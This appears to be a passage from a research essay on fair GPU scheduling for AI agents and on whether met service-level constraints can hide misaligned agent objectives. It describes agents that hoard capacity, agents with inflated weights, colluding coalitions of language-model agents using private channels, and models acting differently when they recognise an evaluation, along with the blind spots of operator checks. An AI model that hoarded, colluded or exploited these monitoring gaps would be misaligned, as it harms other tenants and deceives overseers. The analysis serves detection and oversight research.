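An SLO can limit slowdown directly. Lee and colleagues require each task to finish within five times the time it would need alone. Meeting that target and dividing capacity equally are different goals, as a single GPU that works on one request at a time shows:

| Agents competing at any time | Division of the GPU | Slowdown S | Normalized slowdown U | Target of S ≤ 5 |
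| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Equal | 10 each | 1 each | Missed by all |
| 2 | Equal | 2 each | 1 each | Met by both |
| 2 | Three quarters and one quarter | 1.33 and 4 | 0.67 and 2 | Met by both |

In the first row, the division is perfectly fair, but the provider needs more GPUs. In the last, one agent gets three times as much as the other, yet a monitor that checks only the target reports no problem. (Real GPUs process several requests together and gain efficiency by doing so, which means that every agent can have a U below 1 at once.)

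Giving each agent an equal number of words would not be fair either. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some earlier systems balanced the number of tokens each client received. But a token takes more work to produce when the model has to consult a longer text. In one test with 32 simultaneous requests, lengthening each text from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens made two of the three models 2.7 to 3.8 times slower at producing each token.

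### Where the delays come from

After a model reads a text, it keeps intermediate results, called the KV cache, in GPU memory. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the server can keep the agent's cache or free the memory for other agents. Keeping the cache avoids reloading it or processing the text again, but may leave too little memory for waiting agents to start.

Lee and colleagues replayed 100 recorded coding sessions, with 18 active at a time, and compared keeping the caches with serving requests in order of arrival. Keeping the caches reduced the median normalized slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

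Sharing slows agents with short prompts proportionally more than agents with long ones. When half the jobs had prompts of 16,000 tokens and half had prompts of 176,000, normalized slowdown was 19% to 24% higher for the short jobs than for the long ones. The short jobs shared batches with requests that slowed every step, and the same wait is a larger fraction of a short job.

Limiting how many agents may start can also move delay from execution to the wait for admission. One such policy reduced interference on the GPUs, but its most delayed agents then spent most of their time waiting to be admitted. A provider that measured only the speed of running requests would miss this delay.

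Lee and colleagues built a system called Duru, which puts the agents with the highest normalized slowdown first. If a waiting agent's U reaches 1 and memory is full, Duru pauses other agents to make room for it. Duru also adds GPUs when the 99th percentile of slowdown exceeds the target of 5, because reordering the queue cannot make up for a lack of capacity.

The tests of Duru covered 15 combinations of model, recorded workload and hardware. Compared with a leading existing system, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of normalized slowdown by a geometric mean of 44.4% and kept throughput between 91.8% and 127.4% of that system's. Fairness worsened in one combination, where long new texts slowed agents that were already generating output. Duru could shorten the queue but could not prevent this slowdown.

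In a simulated replay of 48 hours of GitHub Copilot traffic, all the systems used the same rule for adding GPUs:

| System | Tasks that met the target | Average number of GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duru | 97.4% | 76 |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | 93.4% | 89 |
| llm-d | 70.2% | Not reported |

Fairer scheduling helped more agents meet the target with less hardware. But the tests used recorded sessions, which could not react to the scheduler, so they do not show what agents would do to get a larger share.

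Under Duru's definition of a fair share, an agent can't increase its share by starting helpers, because they divide that share among themselves. But a customer who opens a second session counts as two agents. On a server with ten agents, that would raise the customer's share from 1/10 to 2/11. Slowdown also measures the progress of work regardless of its purpose, so an agent stuck in a pointless loop has the same claim to the GPU as one that is fixing a fault.

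### Training language models under a budget

Researchers train language-model systems to stay within budgets, but often they train only one part of the system. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025) trains a controller that decides when to call expert models and leaves the experts unchanged. *BAMAS* (2025) trains a policy that chooses how the agents work together, with strong penalties for exceeding the budget. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) gives each model a multiplier that lowers the controller's reward whenever the controller calls that model.

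*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains the agent that does the task to spread its budget over successive steps. The training uses a separate constraint for each budget size, so complying with one budget cannot offset exceeding another. The paper does not cover several agents drawing on the same budget.

*CLAUSE* (2025) comes closer to the methods used for radio slices and servers. It jointly trains several agents that search a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, with a constrained version of MAPPO. Three multipliers put prices on the links they add, the steps they take and the tokens they use:

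r' = r_accuracy − λ_edge c_edge − λ_latency c_latency − λ_token c_token

But all the agents share one accuracy objective, so they form a team. None of these five systems trains language models with separate objectives to compete for one budget, as tenants on a shared server would.

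## Whether a met constraint can hide a misaligned objective

A server can stay within its capacity and give every tenant the promised service while one of the agents pursues something the operator does not want. The argument that the operator may fail to notice has three premises:

1. The constraints permit more than one joint behaviour.
2. A misaligned agent can produce one of the permitted behaviours.
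3. The operator judges alignment only by whether the constraints hold.

If the constraints leave slack and a misaligned agent can stay within it, meeting the constraints does not prove that the agents are aligned. An operator who checks only the constraints will then mistake a misaligned agent for an aligned one. There are reasonable objections to all three premises, and some are correct for particular systems.

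### One tenant with twice the weight

In the market where three tenants share 60 units of server capacity, the true weights are 30, 20 and 10. Suppose the developers of tenant A's agent train it on a weight of 60 instead of 30. Total demand at price λ is then 90/λ, so the price settles at 1.5 instead of 1.

| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units with the correct weights | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
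| Units when A acts on a weight of 60 | 40 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 60 |
| Change in value, by the true weights | +8.63 | −8.11 | −4.05 | −3.53 |

Welfare, measured with the true weights, falls from 184.98 to 181.44. These numbers have no natural unit, so the loss is easier to judge when converted into capacity. Removing 3.4 units of capacity from a correctly divided server would reduce welfare by the same amount, so the wrong weight wastes almost 6% of the server's capacity.

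### How much room the promises leave

Suppose the provider has promised at least 25 units to A, 12 to B and 6 to C. These promises total 43 units, leaving 17 that could go to anyone. A's agent can act on any weight from about 21 to 70 without breaking a promise or exceeding the capacity. At 70, the tenants get 42, 12 and 6 units and welfare is 179.7. Above 70, B and C fall below their minimums and the operator sees a violation. The promises therefore limit the harm a wrong weight can do unnoticed, but they still allow a wide range of weights.

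Tighter constraints could expose a misaligned objective, but they would be right only while the tenants' needs stayed the same. Promises of exactly 30, 20 and 10 units would leave no slack, so a weight of 60 would show up at once. But if B's true weight rose to 50, the best division would be 20, 33.3 and 6.7 units, which would break the promises to A and C.

Real contracts do not cover every situation because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes time and money. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose using economic and legal research on these gaps as a framework for specifying what AI systems should do. The same three reasons make it hard for a provider to write a separate service-level promise for every situation. A promise about how many units an agent receives also leaves open what the agent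 does with them.

### Why the limit can hold anyway

Some selfish agents take too much and visibly break the limit, as in the resource overreach that Huang and colleagues describe. In one of their tests, five language-model agents share a server that cuts everyone's allocation once combined demand passes a threshold, so an overload is hard to miss.

The throttling rule, however, acts only after an overload, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until total demand fits, largely regardless of which agents respond to it. Suppose A's agent ignores the price and takes 40 units. B and C together demand 30/λ, so the price rises to 1.5, where they demand the remaining 20. The division is the same as when A's agent responded to the price with a weight of 60. The constraint holds because the honest tenants, B and C, reduce their demand to make room for the dishonest one.

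This has limits. An agent that takes more than 60 units will break the constraint whatever the others do, and a sudden increase in one agent's use will cause a temporary excess until the price adjusts. But many misaligned agents would not overuse the resource. A building whose software gave too little weight to its occupants' needs could postpone their demand, which would help the group stay under its cap.

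### Hoarding before a surge

Perhaps a misaligned objective doesn't matter as long as every customer gets the promised service. An operator may reasonably care about what agents do and not about their objectives.

To see where this objection works, suppose tenants A, B and C share 100 units, and the provider has promised to cover their needs of 30, 30 and 20. A's agent holds 50 units although A's customers need only 30. Later, B's need rises to 45.

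| | A holds | B needs | C needs | Total | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the surge, A holds what it needs | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Before the surge, A hoards | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| After the surge, A holds what it needs | 30 | 45 | 20 | 95 | 0 |
| After the surge, A hoards | 50 | 45 | 20 | 115 | 15 |

Until the surge, the hoarding violates no service-level constraint and has no effect that the other tenants would notice, because it only uses up spare capacity. Without the hoarding, the server could have absorbed the surge with 5 units left over.

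The objection would be correct, and the operator could leave the agent alone, if B's need never rose or if A's agent gave up its surplus whenever someone else needed it. But a record of good service is evidence about conditions like those in the record. In new conditions, the agent's behavior depends partly on its objective, so an operator who ignores the objective has little basis for predicting that behavior.

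The case of the tenant with the doubled weight needs a different reply because the harm is already happening. Every customer gets the promised minimum, but the operator wanted to get the most value from the server, and the minimums only partly described that goal.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general theory of agents whose objectives omit things people care about. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

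They prove that if the agent's optimization settles at some final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and so score higher on that objective.

The hoarding agent is a small example, because its objective counts the units it holds but not the spare capacity, which falls from 20 to zero. It would take B's and C's units too if the promises did not protect them. In the theory's terms, a service-level agreement raises the lowest possible value of an attribute.

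One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own examples helps show how much that can achieve. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of a community. The designer values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement:

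| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete objective | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Incomplete objective, no guarantees | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Incomplete objective, at least 3 guaranteed for the other two | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 18.81 |

The guarantees recover about 80% of the loss, although the objective is as incomplete as before. With them in place, diversity and well-being sit exactly at the promised minimum. An operator who finds several services at their minimums has some reason to look more closely, but this doesn't prove the objective is misaligned, because agents with the right objective also end up at a limit whenever it binds.

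The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which the loss has no bound. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. A NeurIPS reviewer summarized the result as saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The NeurIPS meta-review also records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern is fair for shared servers, because service guarantees block off the worst region for the attributes they cover, and because the paper's model has one agent serving one person, so no other person's agent can counteract it.

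Two of the theory's remedies are to stop the agent from changing attributes that its objective omits and to revise the objective regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base the revisions on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra value from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that the increase uses. If the person keeps choosing objectives that trade the least sensitive attribute against the most sensitive one, while everything else stays fixed, the process converges to the best outcome.

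In the market with the doubled weight, the last unit is worth 30/40 = 0.75 to A and 1.5 to both B and C. Moving units away from A raises welfare until the tenants return to the original division. An operator could do this without retraining A's agent, but only if it knew the true weights.

### What else operators can observe

Besides the constraint metrics, most operators track queues, utilization and complaints, any of which might expose a misaligned agent. If A's agent holds 50 units but A's customers use only 30, a utilization report shows the waste, unless the agent fills the other 20 with pointless work. In earlier cases, unmet demand exposed a failure that grid use had hidden, and figures for each radio slice exposed poor service that a pooled average had hidden.

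In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that interaction within groups of agents can produce harmful behaviour that measures of task success do not capture. They imagine agents for an aid organization, two governments and a logistics company delivering medical supplies after an earthquake. All four share the goal of delivering aid, but each government wants its own citizens to be served first. A count of delivered packages would not show whether one government's citizens had been given priority. This is a position paper and reports no experiment.

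More measurements do not automatically solve the problem. Farzulla (2026) points out in *The Axiom of Consent* that a lack of visible conflict can mean that people agree, that they cannot leave, that objecting is too burdensome, or that the chosen measure does not detect the conflict. The working paper also tries to combine alignment, stakes and missing information into a single score for friction between agents, but in its simulations this score predicted lost reward less well than a model that treated the effects separately.

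Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Colosseum*, where they planted misaligned agents among language-model agents with a common task. In their hospital simulation, they added a conflicting instruction to the prompts of a small coalition and gave its members a private channel. They measured overall regret, the normalized shortfall from the best possible total reward for all the agents.

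| Instruction to the coalition | Overall regret if the coalition included the agent that allocates resources | Overall regret if it included only hospital departments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase its own reward but keep the total unchanged | 0.04 to 0.09 | Near the level without a coalition |
| Increase its own reward | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Reduce the total, even at its own expense | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.20 for GPT models, 0.07 for Kimi K2 |

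Overall regret was also about 0.04 to 0.09 without any coalition. Coalitions that controlled the resources usually gained an advantage over the other agents that could not be seen in total welfare, even when nobody had told them to protect that total. Tracking total welfare is stricter than checking a few service targets, so the result is strong evidence against relying on aggregate figures.

It is less clear how far the result applies to trained agents under service-level agreements. The hospital had no such agreements, the agents' objectives came from prompts, each condition used five random seeds, and the auditors knew which agents belonged to the coalition. The coalitions also had at least two members, whereas a single misaligned agent would have no accomplice. An operator who cared only about the total could reasonably say that nothing had gone wrong.

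Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a private channel without any conflicting instruction. In 11 of 19 models, the pair's advantage over the others rose. That is weak evidence of collusion, since chance would produce a rise in about half the models. When the researchers did instruct the pair to favour itself, its advantage rose in 15 of 19. Another language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. Its score rose by at least one point in 15 models with the instruction and in two without it. If some of the uninstructed pairs were favouring themselves, reading their messages would not have revealed most of them.

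The experiments on radio slices, servers and buildings described above did not include a comparable test, in which researchers give one agent a conflicting objective and check whether the service metrics change. Xia and colleagues came fairly close with their corrupted xApp proposals. Their arbiter still met every guarantee, so an operator who checked only the guarantees would not have noticed the corruption.

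### Does enforcement make misalignment harder to notice?

The argument so far shows that misaligned agents can pass a check. It does not establish the stronger claim that enforcing a constraint conceals misalignment, which would require showing that the agents would have been easier to detect without enforcement.

Suppose 10% of agents are misaligned and, without enforcement, 95% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned agents meet their targets. An agent that meets its targets then has a 6.6% chance of being misaligned, so compliance is weak evidence of alignment. If enforcement raises the rate for misaligned agents to 95% as well, the chance returns to 10%, and compliance is no longer evidence of alignment.

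Something similar happens in the tenant market. If the operator kept the price fixed at 1, A's doubled weight would raise total demand to 90 units, and the excess of 30 would trigger an alarm. When the price can adjust, total demand returns to 60 and there is no alarm, but the price rises to 1.5. An operator who records the price still has a sign of trouble, so whether enforcement hides the problem here depends on which numbers the operator records.

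Other kinds of enforcement also produce records. A contract with fines produces a list of the agents fined, which would point to a harvesting agent that keeps stripping thin patches. An arbiter logs the proposals it rejects, but that log can be misleading, as it was when one slice had claimed blocks it did not need.

To test the stronger claim, researchers would need runs with and without a misaligned agent, each with and without enforcement. They would then give an auditor the same types of records from all four groups and compare how often the auditor identified the runs with a misaligned agent. If the auditor did worse under enforcement, the claim would hold for that system and those records.

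### Putting a number on misalignment

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each delegate to their own agent. It separates an agent's alignment with its person from its capability, and also separates alignment from capability for the agents as a group. Group capability measures how well the agents avoid the loss that the price of anarchy describes.

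To measure the alignment of one agent, they list the possible outcomes and write down what each is worth to the person and to the agent. They shift and rescale both lists so that only the relative preferences matter, and then measure the distance between them. With the scaling from their experiments, the result depends only on the correlation ρ between the two lists:

alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

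Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Suppose the hoarding agent can hold 10, 30 or 50 units, and its customers can use at most 30. The three outcomes are then worth 10, 30 and 30 to the customers, but 10, 30 and 50 to the agent. The correlation is 0.87 and the alignment 0.74. If the data include only the outcomes with 10 and 30 units, the alignment is 1, because data in which the agent never had a surplus can't show that it would hoard one.

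The agent with the doubled weight also scores 1, even with complete data, because 60 ln x and 30 ln x rank all outcomes, including gambles between them, identically. It is perfectly aligned with tenant A, but it counts for too much when the system adds up the tenants' values, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of calibration. They prove that aligned and fully capable agents reach an outcome that nobody can improve without hurting someone else, but the total is sure to be the highest only if every agent's scale differs from its person's scale by the same factor. An operator therefore has to check scales as well as preferences.

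Their general bound on lost welfare has terms for poor alignment, capability, cooperation and calibration. In small random games, average welfare rose with each of their four measures. Alignment was easier to estimate from samples than capability, but the samples included the true payoffs of both the people and the agents, which an operator would rarely have.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures misalignment across a whole population as the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. A fuller version also accounts for how much the agents care about those goals. With one hoarder among 100 agents, 99 of the 4,950 pairs conflict, so the score is 2%. If all 100 agents hoard and we count the operator as another member, the score is still about 2%. The score measures how divided a group is, not how much harm a misaligned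 agent can do.

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) compare reward functions directly. They study language-model tasks in which several agents each write one segment of an answer, and measure the largest gap between the agents' combined reward and the intended reward. This measure would detect the doubled weight, but it would also detect a constant bonus of 100 for every outcome, even though that bonus would not change which behaviour is best.

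### Finding the misaligned agent

All these measures need to know at least some of the objectives involved. An operator who does not know them can still run tests, but the tests have different blind spots:

| Test | Agent with the doubled weight | Agent that hoards 50 units | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the load | Missed if only the capacity changes, since A takes two thirds of any amount | Found once B needs more than 30 units | A safe way to create a surge |
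| Calculate each tenant's welfare | Found, since B and C lose value | Missed until the surge | The true weights |
| Replace A's agent | Found, since the price falls to 1 and welfare rises by 3.53 | Found, since 20 units become free | A trustworthy replacement |
| Track the multiplier | Suspicious, since the price is 1.5 instead of 1 | Missed until demand exceeds capacity | An expected price |
| Inspect the reward | Found if the weight is visible | Found if the reward counts units held | Access to the reward |

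The load test works better if the operator changes the suspected agent's own load. When A's customers need only 10 units, a well-behaved agent should release the other 20, while a hoarder keeps them. The operator can see which happens without putting B's service at risk. A staged test may be less reliable with language-model agents because, as Nakamura and colleagues note, models may behave differently when they recognize an evaluation.

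A high multiplier shows that demand is high relative to capacity but not why. The price would also be 1.5 if A's customers really did value capacity twice as much as before, or if a fault had cut an honest market's capacity to 40 units. The operator can calculate the weight each agent is acting on by multiplying the price by the tenant's allocation, which for A gives 1.5 × 40 = 60. To decide whether 60 is wrong, the operator still has to find out what A's customers need.

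Replacing the agent is the most informative test in both examples, but it can be slow because the other agents may need time to adapt, as the serverless functions did when newcomers joined. An improvement also does not prove that the old agent had a bad objective, since the replacement may just be better trained. To check, the operator could train a new agent on the old reward and see whether the problem returns.

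Nakamura and colleagues avoid live replacement by calculating what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently while the others kept their choices. Each agent's regret is the reward it could have gained this way, and a coalition has an advantage if its members have less regret than the other agents. The calculation takes little compute because the tasks have only one round of decisions.

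Measuring each tenant's regret with the others' shares fixed would not work for the three tenants at full capacity. B cannot take another unit without breaking the limit, so B has no regret, and neither do the others. The test has to let several tenants' shares change together, as they do when the price settles again after a replacement.

Inspecting the reward is the most direct method if the operator has access to it. But a vendor may refuse access, and an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its developers wrote down. Nakamura and colleagues capture this difference with two numbers for each agent: the weight its instructions put on a conflicting objective, and the weight its behaviour suggests it puts on that objective. If the conflicting objective shows up only in the behaviour, the operator won't find it by reading the prompt.

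Two further defences, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, both significantly reduced collusion in tests with language-model agents. An operator could use the second defence against hoarding by comparing the capacity an agent says it needs with the traffic its customers send.
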